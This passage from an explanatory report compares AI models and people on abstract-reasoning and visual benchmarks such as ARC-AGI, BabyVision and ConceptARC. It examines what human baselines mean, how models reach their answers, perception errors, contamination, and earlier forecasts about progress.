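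The evidence on prompts is mixed. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested 12 models on 1,145 impossible requests surrounded by numbers, such as filling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. They kept requests that had fooled a strong model, so low scores were expected. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. The models often had the relevant knowledge. The researchers took cases in which four models had noticed the problem but complied anyway, and asked only about the underlying fact. More than 90% of the answers were correct. Telling models to check first whether a task was feasible raised scores substantially.

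But every request in that test is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. Li and colleagues' pairs would expose such a model. None of the prompts they tried improved results on those pairs by more than a few points. One prompt, which told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most obvious resource was missing, made the model apply nonexistent requirements 31 percentage points more often and hardly changed how often it caught real ones.

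## How easy the tasks are for people

Claims that a task is easy for people depend on human scores, which can mean different things. On BabyVision and Humanity's Sixth Sense, adults answered more than 90% of the questions correctly. ARC Prize reports a human score of 100% on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, but this means only that at least two people solved each puzzle or game. The average tester solved about two-thirds of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles they tried, and most attempts at the public ARC-AGI-3 games ended before the last level.

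### What "humans score 100%" means

Suppose ten people each try the same four puzzles, with these results:

| Puzzle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Solved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | 8 |
| B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | | ✓ | ✓ | 6 |
| C | ✓ | | | | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ | | 4 |
| D | | | | | | | ✓ | | | ✓ | 2 |

The ten people succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts, an average score of 50%. At least two people solved each puzzle, so the group counts as solving 100%. The best individual, person 1, solved three puzzles and scored 75%. An AI that did the same would beat the other nine people, but a leaderboard that put humans at 100% would show it 25 points behind.

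A rule that requires two solvers lets in some hard puzzles. If only one person in five can solve a puzzle, the chance that at least two of ten testers solve it is

*1 − 0.8^10 − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8^9 ≈ 62%*

ARC Prize left out or revised the puzzles and games that did not meet this standard, so the human score had to be 100%.

Two people tried ARC-AGI-1's private tasks and scored 97% and 98%. Together, the two solved every task, according to Chollet and colleagues. *ARC-AGI-2* doesn't identify them, but it attributes scores above 97% to people "at the higher end of the intelligence distribution".

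### Online workers on ARC-AGI-1

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) recruited a broader sample of 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Most received five tasks, picked at random from either the public training set or the harder public evaluation set. Participants earned $10, plus $1 if they had solved one randomly chosen task and described the solution adequately. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average for training tasks and 29 minutes for evaluation tasks.

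| | Training tasks | Evaluation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average, one attempt | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Average, two attempts | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Average, three attempts | 76.2% | 64.2% |
| Tasks solved by at least one person | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The last row is more informative than ARC Prize's 100% because Chollet had published these tasks years earlier and nobody removed the ones that people failed. About ten people tried each evaluation task, so a larger group might have solved the few that nobody solved.

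A third of the workers solved every evaluation task they tried, while a sixth solved none. About a quarter of those given evaluation tasks dropped out early. The three-attempt average would fall to 55.9% if they had failed every task they skipped, and rise to 68.9% if they had solved them all.

LeGris and colleagues stress that their averages describe paid internet workers at that rate of pay, not a fixed measure of human ability. Some mistakes look like lack of effort, since about 9% of wrong answers to evaluation tasks were copies of a grid already on the screen.

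### The conflicting figures for ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize tested people on ARC-AGI-2 in person, mostly in San Diego. Up to 34 people took part at a time, each working alone at a computer. According to *ARC-AGI-2*, 407 people took part in 515 sessions of 90 minutes. They received $115 to $150 for attending and $5 for each task they solved. How well they did was not clearly related to their occupation, education in mathematics or experience with puzzles.

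At least five averages from this study are in circulation:

| Average | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 60% | The figure given at the launch in March 2025 |
| 62% | All attempts at test grids, including tasks that ARC Prize later rejected |
| 66% | Attempts at test grids, apparently for the tasks that remained |
| 75% | The success rate on each task, averaged over tasks |
| 48% to 53% | Solvers per semi-private task, divided by nine or ten testers |

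Johnivan (2025), in *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’*, reported the 60% and a cost of $17 per task, which presumably includes a share of the attendance fee. Testing continued until May, so the 60% was probably an early version of the 62%. The 75% gives every task equal weight, regardless of how many people tried it. It probably also includes training tasks, and ARC Prize put the tasks that most people solved easily in the training set.

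The lowest estimate starts from a histogram in the paper, which implies that about 4.8 people solved the average semi-private task. *ARC-AGI-2*, in the summary on ARC Prize's website, says that nine or ten people tried each task, and 4.8 out of nine is 53%. But this probably divides by too many people. The study recorded 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids, or 7.3 per grid. Some tasks have more than one test grid, and dividing the same attempts by the 1,417 tasks gives 9.5. The "nine or ten" may therefore count a person twice for trying two grids of one task. With 7.3 testers, the success rate is

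*4.8 ÷ 7.3 ≈ 66%*

which matches the published figure. This assumes that the semi-private tasks had a typical number of testers, but it makes 66% the best available estimate for the average person.

The times per task conflict too. The website's summary gives an average of 2.3 minutes, while *ARC-AGI-3* says that an ARC-AGI-2 task takes people about 300 seconds. The paper on ARC-AGI-2 shows that 2.3 minutes is the median time per test grid, and gives 2.7 minutes as the average for completing a task. An average of 300 seconds per attempt is impossible, because 515 sessions of 90 minutes allow only 3.5 minutes for each of the 13,405 attempts. The higher figure may count time spent on failures. If each attempt took 2.7 minutes, then dividing the total by the 8,277 successful attempts gives

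*2.7 × 13,405 ÷ 8,277 ≈ 4.4 minutes*

or about 260 seconds for each correct grid.

*ARC-AGI-3* says that ARC-AGI-1 tasks take people about 30 seconds, but LeGris and colleagues measured over four minutes per attempt on training tasks and over six and a half on evaluation tasks. People spent much of that time drawing the answer, but the estimated thinking time alone, for those who succeeded, was still 66 seconds on training tasks and 97 seconds on evaluation tasks.

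### Unfinished games in ARC-AGI-3

For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize reports testing 458 members of the public in San Francisco. (The figure in the technical report is 486, with no explanation of the difference.) Sessions again lasted 90 minutes, and participants received about $130 for attending plus $5 for each game they finished. Staff asked players to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game and stopped them at 30. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes, and people got through about nine games per session.

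Across the 25 public games, players finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Giving each game equal weight raises this to 45%. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35 and two of 12 finished sp80. The hidden games are harder, so completion rates there are probably lower.

People can understand a game without finishing it. At least eight of the people who didn't finish bp35 completed six or more of its nine levels. This partial progress fits OpenAI's estimate that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, slightly above the completion rate. However, *ARC-AGI-3* excludes attempts of 30 actions or fewer and sessions in which people rushed through games with little effort. Including them would lower the completion rate.

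ARC Prize changed the baseline for each level from the second-best player to the median player to reduce the effect of luck. In at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could rule out the shortest solution. A player who chose wrong could lose much of the score, however well they played afterwards. ARC Prize raised the cap on level scores at the same time, because players who beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100%.

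According to ARC Prize, the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI. That is surprisingly little for people, since a player who matches the median now gets full marks for a level and would often have got much less before. Part of the reason may be that later levels carry the most weight and have the fewest finishers. When only two people finish a level, the slower one counts as the median. That player is also the second-best, so the baseline stays the same.

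Even the median finisher does better than a typical person. If four people out of ten finish, the baseline is the third-best of the ten, so an AI that scores 100% has done better than most people would.

### Three smaller studies

The nine people behind SimpleBench's human score of 83.7% answered only some of the questions, and Epoch AI calls the figure provisional.

For BabyVision, 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree answered all 388 questions and averaged 94.1%. Chen and colleagues also gave 80 children from a single school population, 20 each at ages three, six, ten and 12, one 45-minute class period to answer a 20-question version. On this version, Gemini 3 Pro scored above the three-year-olds and about 20 points below the six-year-olds, so the three-year-olds must have got many questions wrong. These results don't support Chen and colleagues' claim that "even 3-year-olds" can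 solve such tasks effortlessly. The comparison with six-year-olds is rough, since 20 points is only four questions.

The 20 annotators Guo and colleagues recruited through a data-annotation company scored 93.1% on Humanity's Sixth Sense, a test of 522 questions. They said they were sure of 459 answers, and 94.1% of those were right. They said they were unsure of the other 63, and 85.7% of those were right. Since there were 522 answers in total, each question apparently got one human answer.

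None of these studies reports how much individual scores varied, but the possible error from testing so few people can be estimated. The margin around an average is roughly

*2 × standard deviation of individual scores ÷ √(number of people)*

| Group | People | Margin if the standard deviation is 5 points | Margin if it is 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleBench | 9 | ±3.3 points | ±6.7 points |
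| BabyVision, adults | 16 | ±2.5 points | ±5.0 points |
| BabyVision, each age group of children | 20 | ±2.2 points | ±4.5 points |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | 20 | ±2.2 points | ±4.5 points |

It is reasonable to assume a standard deviation of at least five points for annotators' scores on Humanity's Sixth Sense, because each annotator answered about 26 questions and luck alone would produce that much variation. The margins of error account only for chance differences between people, not for the effect of testing graduates or professional annotators instead of a cross-section of the public.

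### When models passed the human scores

The answer depends heavily on which human score you use. The dates below are the earliest at which the scores discussed in this report show a model ahead of people.

| Test | Human score | When a model passed it |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 60.2%, average online worker with two attempts | December 2024 (o3 preview, 75.7%) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 98%, the better of two chosen testers | June 2026 (98.5%) |
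| ARC-AGI-2 | 53%, the low estimate of the average | December 2025 (GPT-5.2 Pro, 54.2%) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 60% to 66%, the other averages per attempt | February 2026 (Land's solver, 72.9%) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 75%, averaged over tasks | April 2026 (GPT-5.5, 85%) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 100%, at least two solvers per task | Not matched by late November 2026 (best commercial score 95.8%) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 48%, estimated average tester | September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% on the standard harness) |
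| ARC-AGI-3 | 100%, based on the median finisher of each level | Matched in November 2026 (GPT-6.2 Astra with an adapter) |
| SimpleBench | 83.7%, average of nine people | September 2026 (86.6%, unverified) |
| BabyVision | 94.1%, average adult | Not by July 2026 (90.5% with Python) |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | 93.1%, annotators | Not by late October 2026 (55.4%) |

People and models were not always tested on the same tasks. For example, LeGris's workers worked on public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, while the o3 preview worked on semi-private ones. The semi-private tasks are generally thought to be harder, so this difference probably doesn't explain o3's lead. *ARC-AGI-2* says the preview surpassed the "nominal human baseline". That baseline must be an average, because even the preview's more expensive run scored about ten points below the two chosen testers.

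On SimpleBench, the models' lead over people is smaller than the margin of error, so even a verified score of 86.6% would not show whether models have passed people. The 3.6-point gap on BabyVision is about as large as that benchmark's margin of error. The gap on Humanity's Sixth Sense is nearly 38 points, far too large to be explained by the choice of 20 annotators.

### Whether the comparisons are fair

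ARC Prize says that people and AI received identical information in ARC-AGI-3 and that neither had an advantage. The information may be the same, but people see the screen, while a model usually receives it as text. One remedy is to test models on both text and images, as *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) does with ConceptARC, a set of grid puzzles grouped by concept. It compares people with three reasoning models, which it tests with and without access to Python.

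Giving an answer is harder for people than for models, because people have to set the size of the output grid and colour its squares with a mouse, while a model writes the grid out. In the study by LeGris and colleagues, about 26% of people's wrong answers to evaluation tasks had the wrong height or width, compared with about 10% or less of the wrong answers from two AI systems. Some of the people who got the size wrong may have known the rule.

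LeGris's workers also learned whether each attempt was right before they tried again, and their average rose from 47.8% to 60.2% on the second attempt. A solver that submits two answers together gets no such feedback. Extra attempts raise a model's score when the best one counts, as on ZeroBench, or when a system can choose among many candidates, as the o3 preview did. Averaging three attempts, as Guo and colleagues did, makes a score more precise without raising it.

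Motivation is harder to equalise. The Mechanical Turk workers earned nearly the same whether they tried hard or not. The in-person testers earned $5 per success within a fixed 90 minutes, so they could earn more by abandoning a difficult puzzle for an easier one. ARC Prize discarded the sessions of some ARC-AGI-3 players for doing this. People may also tire over a long session, whereas a model's performance need not decline as it does more puzzles. The human averages from these studies therefore probably underestimate what rested, highly motivated people could do.

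Models have advantages in practice and tools over the people they are compared with. The workers on ARC-AGI-1 had a single tutorial puzzle, while developers can train a model on thousands of public ones. ARC Prize lists a system called Tycho with a self-reported score of 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Its designers could study those games beforehand, but the human players could not. The model that came within four points of adults on BabyVision could write programs to analyse the pictures.

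### Which tests are easy for people

The evidence that tasks are easy, at least for adults, is strongest for Humanity's Sixth Sense and BabyVision, where individuals got more than 90% of answers right without any pooling of results. Of the two, the evidence is somewhat weaker for Humanity's Sixth Sense, because its makers kept only questions on which reviewers agreed. BabyVision's tasks are not all equally easy, since adults scored only 77.8% on questions about unfolded cubes. SimpleBench is fairly easy, although its nine test-takers missed about one question in six.

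ARC-AGI-1 contains many easy puzzles, but as a whole it is easy only for able and motivated people. The typical online worker failed two in five evaluation tasks, even with a second attempt. ARC-AGI-2 is better described as solvable without special training than as easy. The post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* includes it among "problems which are easy for humans", but gives the average human score as 60%. Few people would call an exam easy if the average candidate failed a third or more of it. "Easy" is an even less accurate description of ARC-AGI-3 beyond its opening levels.

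The early gaps were real. When o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, the average tester scored about 60 points higher. Models passed the average tester in about February 2026, but anyone who takes 100% as the human score will conclude that AI still trailed people that November.

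## How models reach their answers

A score shows how often a model was right, but not how it reached its answers. To find out, researchers have asked models to state the rule behind an answer, presented the same puzzle in different forms, read records of models' reasoning and examined the values inside a network. In a 2025 study of simple grid puzzles, more than a quarter of the best model's correct answers came with a rule that the puzzles' designers had not intended. The same model did far worse when given the puzzles as pictures, though it often still described the right rule.

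### Right answers from unintended rules

ConceptARC is a 2023 set of grid puzzles that Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and her colleagues designed to be easier than ARC-AGI-1. It covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", with 30 test grids for each. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Mitchell's group asked three reasoning models from the first half of 2025 to state a rule in words along with each answer. The researchers then judged whether each rule matched the one the designers intended, fitted the demonstrations in some other way, or didn't fit them.

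One puzzle requires removing the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the objects by size, broke ties by the digit that stood for their colour, and removed the first two. This rule fitted the demonstrations only by coincidence, and it gave the wrong answer on the test grid. Another puzzle requires finding the shape at the bottom of a pile of overlapping shapes. Claude Sonnet 4 instead looked for the colour that filled the smallest share of the space it spanned. That rule works on all of the puzzle's test grids, so no one could have detected it from accuracy alone.

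The table covers puzzles that the models received as digits, with access to Python. People saw pictures.

| | Correct answers | Of these, intended rule | Another rule that fits | Rule that doesn't fit | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
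| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 7% of people's. The human figure is uncertain because many of people's rules were unclear or missing. If all of those had been unintended or wrong, the human figure would be 26%. They more likely resembled the rules the researchers could classify, 9% of which were unintended or wrong.

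The rule a model states may not be the one it used, but in this study the stated rule matched the model's grid in at least 92% of the text answers, whether or not the grid was right. When the researchers ran 48 test grids three times, the stated rule fell into the same category every time for only about 55% of them. A model that takes a shortcut on one attempt may therefore solve the same puzzle in the intended way on another.

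A rule that depends on a coincidence will fail on puzzles that lack it. An unintended rule isn't necessarily a mistake, though, and nobody has tested whether people would use similar shortcuts if they received digits.

### Applying one rule in several ways

In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) checked whether models that solve a puzzle can also use its rule in other ways. They tested five models from around the start of 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks. For each task, the model had to write the rule as a program, tell valid examples from faulty ones, invent a new example, repair a broken one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input.

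The three proprietary models solved 84% to 89% of the ordinary puzzles. Across all five models, the share of tasks on which a model passed all five tests ranged from 21% to 58%. Much of this drop could come simply from requiring five successes. A model with an independent 85% chance of passing each test would pass all five on

*0.85^5 ≈ 44%*

of tasks. Nor is there a human score for the five tests, so it is unclear how well a person who solved the puzzle would do. The stronger evidence is that models often contradicted their own rule even when they had written it correctly as a program.

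*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège et al., 2026) tested consistency with 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids. The best of the eight open reasoning models tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the grids. If it had always solved either all or none of a puzzle's grids, it would have solved all ten in 63.5% of puzzles. If its success on each grid had been independent of the others, it would have done so in only about 1%. It actually did so in 23%, and it solved at least one grid in 93%. So in most puzzles, the model either knew only part of the rule or made mistakes when applying it.

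Mondorf and colleagues also recorded Qwen3.5-27B's internal values just after it had read the last demonstration, to check whether puzzles that require the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, produce similar values. They compared each puzzle with one that required the same operation and one that required a different operation. In a middle layer of the network, the values were closer for the puzzle with the same operation 73% of the time, against 50% by chance. The figure was still 72% when they compared only puzzles that looked alike.

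This is evidence that the model encodes more than what the grids look like. However, the result is a correlation, so the model may not use this information when it answers. Researchers could test that by changing the internal values and seeing whether the answer changes to match.

### The same puzzles as pictures

As early as 2023, Mitchell (2023), in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, reported that GPT-4V, which could take images, did substantially worse on ConceptARC than the text-only GPT-4. The difference was still very large for the models of 2025. These are their scores at medium reasoning effort:

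| | Digits | Picture | Picture, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |

The models often got the grid size wrong, put objects slightly out of place or mixed up colours. Python helped o3 because the model could use image-processing software to read the squares. Even when the models could use Python, Mitchell's group found visual errors in about half of o3's answers and three-quarters of Gemini's.

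Some models found the intended rule but failed to draw the correct grid. When given pictures and Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the test grids and drew the correct grid for 29%. For Gemini, the figures were 24% and 6%. Accuracy on the grids therefore understated how often these models found the rule.

But misreading the pictures also made the rules harder to find. The study's breakdown implies that, with digits, o3 stated the intended rule about 57% of the time and Gemini 46%, both well above their rates with pictures. Claude's rate fell from about 57% with digits to 14% with pictures.

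### The perception hypothesis

The perception hypothesis is that models fail many abstract puzzles because they misread the picture, rather than because they can't find the rule. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tried to separate the two steps. They first had a model describe each picture on its own, so that no description could contain clues from comparing pictures. A model then attempted the puzzle with the descriptions added. The paper dates from December 2025 but used much older models: GPT-4o from 2024 and LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023.

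| Test | Solver | Without descriptions | With descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC (small grid puzzles) | GPT-4o | 8.1% | 20.1%, using its own |
| Bongard-LOGO (finding what a set of drawings has in common) | GPT-4o | 62.0% | 73.0%, using its own |
| ACRE (working out which objects light up a board) | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0% | 34.5%, using its own |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0% | 82.5%, using GPT-4o's |

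GPT-4o scored 93.0% on ACRE by itself, so most of its lead over LLaVA-1.5 on that test came from reading the pictures better.

Wang and colleagues also sorted samples of wrong answers by the first step that had gone wrong. Without descriptions, 103 of 120 failures began with a misreading. With each model's own descriptions, misreadings fell to 62, but reasoning errors rose from 17 to 34. This suggests that the models could not have solved some of the puzzles they misread, so perfect sight would have corrected fewer than 103 of the failures. Writing a description also gives a model an extra step of work and directs it towards objects, which might help even if it had read the picture correctly.

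Presenting puzzles as digits is another way to test the perception hypothesis, because there is no picture to misread. On ConceptARC, GPT-4o scored 0% with pictures and 14.6% with digits, so it would probably have failed most of the puzzles even if it had read the pictures perfectly. o3 scored 5.6% with pictures and 77.1% with digits. The hypothesis therefore fits the reasoning models of 2025 better than the older models on which Wang and colleagues tested it.

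Models normally receive ARC-AGI puzzles as digits, so trouble reading images can't directly explain their low official scores. The digit format might, since it hides shapes that people see at once. Wang and colleagues point out that people also find the puzzles much harder in that form. But models went from about 5% to over 90% on ARC-AGI-1 without a change of format, so the digits did not prevent them from finding the rules.

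In a vision-language model, the image encoder, which turns patches of a picture into numbers, may drop a detail, or the language model may fail to use a detail that the encoder kept. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found evidence of the second problem using BlindTest, the test with touching circles and crossing lines. They trained simple classifiers on the output of image encoders and found that it contained enough information to solve the tasks, even though the language models answered wrongly. Outsiders can examine encoders this way only in open models, so the result may not apply to GPT-4o or Gemini.

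### Putting shapes into words

BabyVision (Chen et al.) argues more specifically that models turn what they see into words before reasoning about it, and lose whatever the words don't capture. For example, "it curves up to the right and crosses another line" may describe several lines in a tangle, while a person can follow the right one by eye. Gemini 3 Pro's errors fit this account, because it switched lines at a crossing and tried to work out a solid structure's appearance from the heights of its columns.

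Wang and colleagues' finding that descriptions help is compatible with this result if some pictures are easier to describe than others. A small grid can be put into words almost completely, unlike a tangle of curves, and the models in the experiment still had the original pictures. Chen and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with this explanation. The image generators they tested could draw their answers but solved no mazes, so allowing an answer without words is not enough by itself.

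### Three errors in the ARC-AGI-3 games

In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded runs by two models that scored below 1% on the games. The Foundation wrote a correct strategy for each public game and used AI coding tools to compare it with the models' reasoning. People then checked the findings. The analysis describes three common errors:

- **Noticing an effect without working out the game.** In cd82, the player has to turn a bucket the right way and dip it in paint to copy a target picture. By its sixth move, Claude Opus 4.7 had seen that one key turned the bucket and another applied paint, but it never combined the two.
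- **Mistaking the game for a familiar one.** GPT-5.5 treated ls20, which is about combinations of keys, as the arcade game *Breakout*. The Decoder quotes it as guessing that there were "bricks at the top and a paddle".
- **Winning a level without understanding why.** Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 moves while believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to match and push shapes, but it kept clicking on the targets.

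The first error was the most common, though the Foundation did not publish counts. Opus tended to commit to a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but then move on to others. In ar25, a game with mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirroring but then considered *Tetris*, *Pong* and other games. The comparison is imperfect. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the official test, so the Foundation had to use separate runs that encouraged it to do so.

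Poor memory may have contributed to the first and third errors, since the standard harness kept a model's notes but not its private reasoning. Forgetting is a less convincing explanation for why a model saw *Breakout* in ls20.

Later models gradually overcame these errors. ARC Prize found that in June, Claude Opus 4.8 treated the games as systems of objects instead of pictures, but still committed to a wrong sub-goal. In July, Claude Opus 5 wrote equations for reflections and finished five public games that no earlier model had beaten. In September, GPT-6 Astra, with its reasoning preserved, beat the human median on almost every level, so it could not have regularly misunderstood the controls or carried false theories into the next level.

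This is an inference from scores and selected examples, because nobody has published a repeat of the 160-run analysis with these models. It also applies only to the strongest models. ARC Prize lists Meta's Muse Spark Open at 0.42% and Inception's Mercury 3 Preview at 0.17%, both in October 2026.

### Signs of contamination

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Chollet and colleagues reported that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code without being told it, which is the most direct sign of contamination in ARC-AGI. The code is arbitrary, so the model must have learned it in training, probably from public ARC tasks or discussions of them. This doesn't show that the model had seen any hidden puzzles.

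To measure how much models depend on the usual digits, Mitchell's group ran a preliminary experiment that replaced each digit with a symbol, such as "!" for 0. They gave the public puzzles to GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. Its average score over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The rules had not changed, so the group concluded that the model had overfitted to the digits. But symbols might also be harder to process for other reasons, for instance if the software combines several into one token. Swapping the digits among themselves would be a cleaner test, because it would change the colour code but keep the familiar format. Even if familiarity explains the whole drop, GPT-5.2 still solved about two-thirds of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without the usual digits.

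New puzzles give less clear evidence because they may also be harder. The eight models that Mondorf and colleagues tested averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC, which has been public since 2023, but 31% on the new puzzles. Contamination may explain part of the difference, but some of the new puzzles also add steps. In the counting puzzles, for example, the solver now has to draw the count as coloured bars on top of the original grid. Beger and colleagues wrote 50 new puzzles by hand, and the models they tested passed all five tests on only 1% to 8% of them. These puzzles were probably also harder than those in ARC-AGI-1.

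A developer can also prepare a model for hidden puzzles without having seen them. The generator that Mondorf and colleagues built combines a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action. One puzzle might recolour the objects inside a rectangle, and another might recolour those above it. With 20 choices for each part, there would be up to

*20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000*

combinations, before any change of colour or size. The program also produces the correct answers, so the puzzles suit reinforcement learning. A model that practised on them could learn which operations are common and try those first on a new puzzle. The generator can express every puzzle in the original ConceptARC, which shows how thoroughly such practice could cover a test.

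Hidden test sets prevent a model from memorising the answers, as long as they don't leak, but they don't prevent it from practising on similar puzzles. A new format is a better safeguard, at least for a while. GPT-5.5 scored 85% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but 0.43% on the games of ARC-AGI-3, so whatever it had learned about the puzzles was little help in the games.

Once the games were public, developers could also prepare for them. The Decoder notes that Claude Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was developed after the format became known, and suggests that Anthropic could have trained it on similar games. Opus 5's smaller gains on Guanghan Ning's private Witness games are consistent with this but don't prove it. Greg Kamradt pointed out that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, so one weak result on an unusual Witness game might be isolated. Ning later said that Opus 5 had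 made broader gains on Witness too. Targeted practice and better general reasoning may both have contributed to Opus 5's gains.

### Which explanation fits which tests

Misreading is the best explanation for most failures on picture tests. It accounts for much of o3's sharp drop in accuracy on ConceptARC pictures, and it was the most common cause of errors on Humanity's Sixth Sense. Another explanation is that models lose information about shapes when they put a picture into words. This fits failures on tangled lines and solid structures best. It fits failures on clocks less well, because the position of a hand is easy to state once a model has read it correctly.

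Difficulty in finding and applying the rule better explains models' failures on grid puzzles given as digits. Models improved greatly on the same format when they could reason at length, and even capable ones sometimes applied a rule inconsistently or relied on a coincidence. Contamination probably raised some of the later scores, but GPT-5.2's results with symbols suggest contamination was not the main reason for the improvement on ARC-AGI-1.

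The early failures on ARC-AGI-3 seem to combine weak testing of theories with poor memory. The *Breakout* error also resembles the failures on altered riddles, where models answered the famous version instead of the one they were given. Familiarity can therefore raise scores when a new puzzle resembles the practice material, but lower them when the resemblance is misleading.

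## What was inferred from the gaps

Sceptics and optimists both treated models' failures at puzzles that people find easy as evidence about where AI was heading. The sceptics were right that making base models larger would not be enough to solve the ARC-AGI puzzles, but wrong about how long AI would take to solve them. The ARC Prize Foundation was wrong about which differences between people and AI would remain in its interactive games.

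### Forecasts and outcomes

Chollet and Zapier co-founder Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize in June 2024. In a podcast interview that day, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether a language model might solve 80% of the puzzles within a year. Chollet was "pretty skeptical". He saw a language model as a huge memory that could blend stored patterns but could not work out a new method for an unfamiliar task. Knoop said that "ARC is going to take years to solve".

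Patel described friends who were far more hopeful. They expected developers to start rewarding models within a couple of years for reasoning that led to correct answers. Patel pointed to earlier benchmarks, on which models' success rates had risen slowly from one in a thousand to one in ten and then quickly to the top of the scale. He asked why ARC should be different.

But the optimists misjudged the models available at the time. At a dinner shortly before the interview, Patel showed a puzzle to some experienced machine-learning researchers, who were sure a language model could solve it. They gave ChatGPT a screenshot, and it failed.

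Two years later, GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* raised the possibility that such low scores were "a fleeting artifact" that would disappear once models had better memory.

| Forecast | Source | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A language model probably won't reach 80% on ARC-AGI-1 within a year | Chollet, June 2024 | The o3 preview scored 87.5% six months later, but the o3 that OpenAI released scored 53% |
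| The puzzles will take years to solve | Knoop, June 2024 | Six months for the o3 preview; two and a half years for the offline competition, by then on ARC-AGI-2 |
| Developers will add reasoning training within a couple of years | Patel's friends, June 2024 | They did so within months |
| Models built to take images may do much better | A view Patel put to Chollet, June 2024 | Scores rose on grids given as text; o3 did far worse with pictures |
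| AI will need more moves than people in new games | ARC Prize, before March 2026 | GPT-6 Astra needed fewer on 96% of levels in September 2026 |
| Low ARC-AGI-3 scores may not last | The Algorithmic Bridge, July 2026 | GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% within two months, with its reasoning preserved |

Chollet had qualified his forecast by saying that if a model did reach 80%, people should look at how, because training on millions of similar puzzles would still be memorization. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on only about 300 public ARC tasks, but outsiders don't know what else was in its training data. The forecast looks right only if we exclude models that people couldn't use, such as the preview.

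Chollet and Patel also disagreed about how well people score on average. Chollet said that average people had scored about 85%, which Knoop gave as the reason for the competition's 85% target. Patel suspected that the true average was lower, and the larger study by LeGris and colleagues later supported him, finding lower averages even with three attempts.

### Scale or a new ingredient

There is good evidence that size alone was not enough. Developers made base models more than 10,000 times larger between 2020 and early 2024, according to *ARC-AGI-2*, yet GPT-4o scored only 5% on ARC-AGI-1. Chollet later observed that the much larger GPT-4.5 reached only about 10%, according to The Decoder. Chollet (2025) wrote in a conference talk abstract, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, that "large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization." The latest base models still did poorly on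 ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, according to *ARC-AGI-3*.

Patel's friends would have accepted much of this. They also thought something was missing, but disagreed with Chollet mainly about how hard it would be to add. They believed a large model had already learned most of the concepts it needed and only had to learn to use them deliberately, while Chollet called deliberate reasoning "the hard part". OpenAI's o3 preview settled much of that disagreement in the friends' favour. Chollet wrote on 20 December 2024, in a statement quoted by Simon Willison: "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3."

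Reasoning training is at least partly scale if "scale" means spending more computation on the same general kind of neural network. It is something else if "scale" means more parameters and more text, since small reasoning models beat much larger base models on the grid puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes it as both a key innovation and a second way of scaling.

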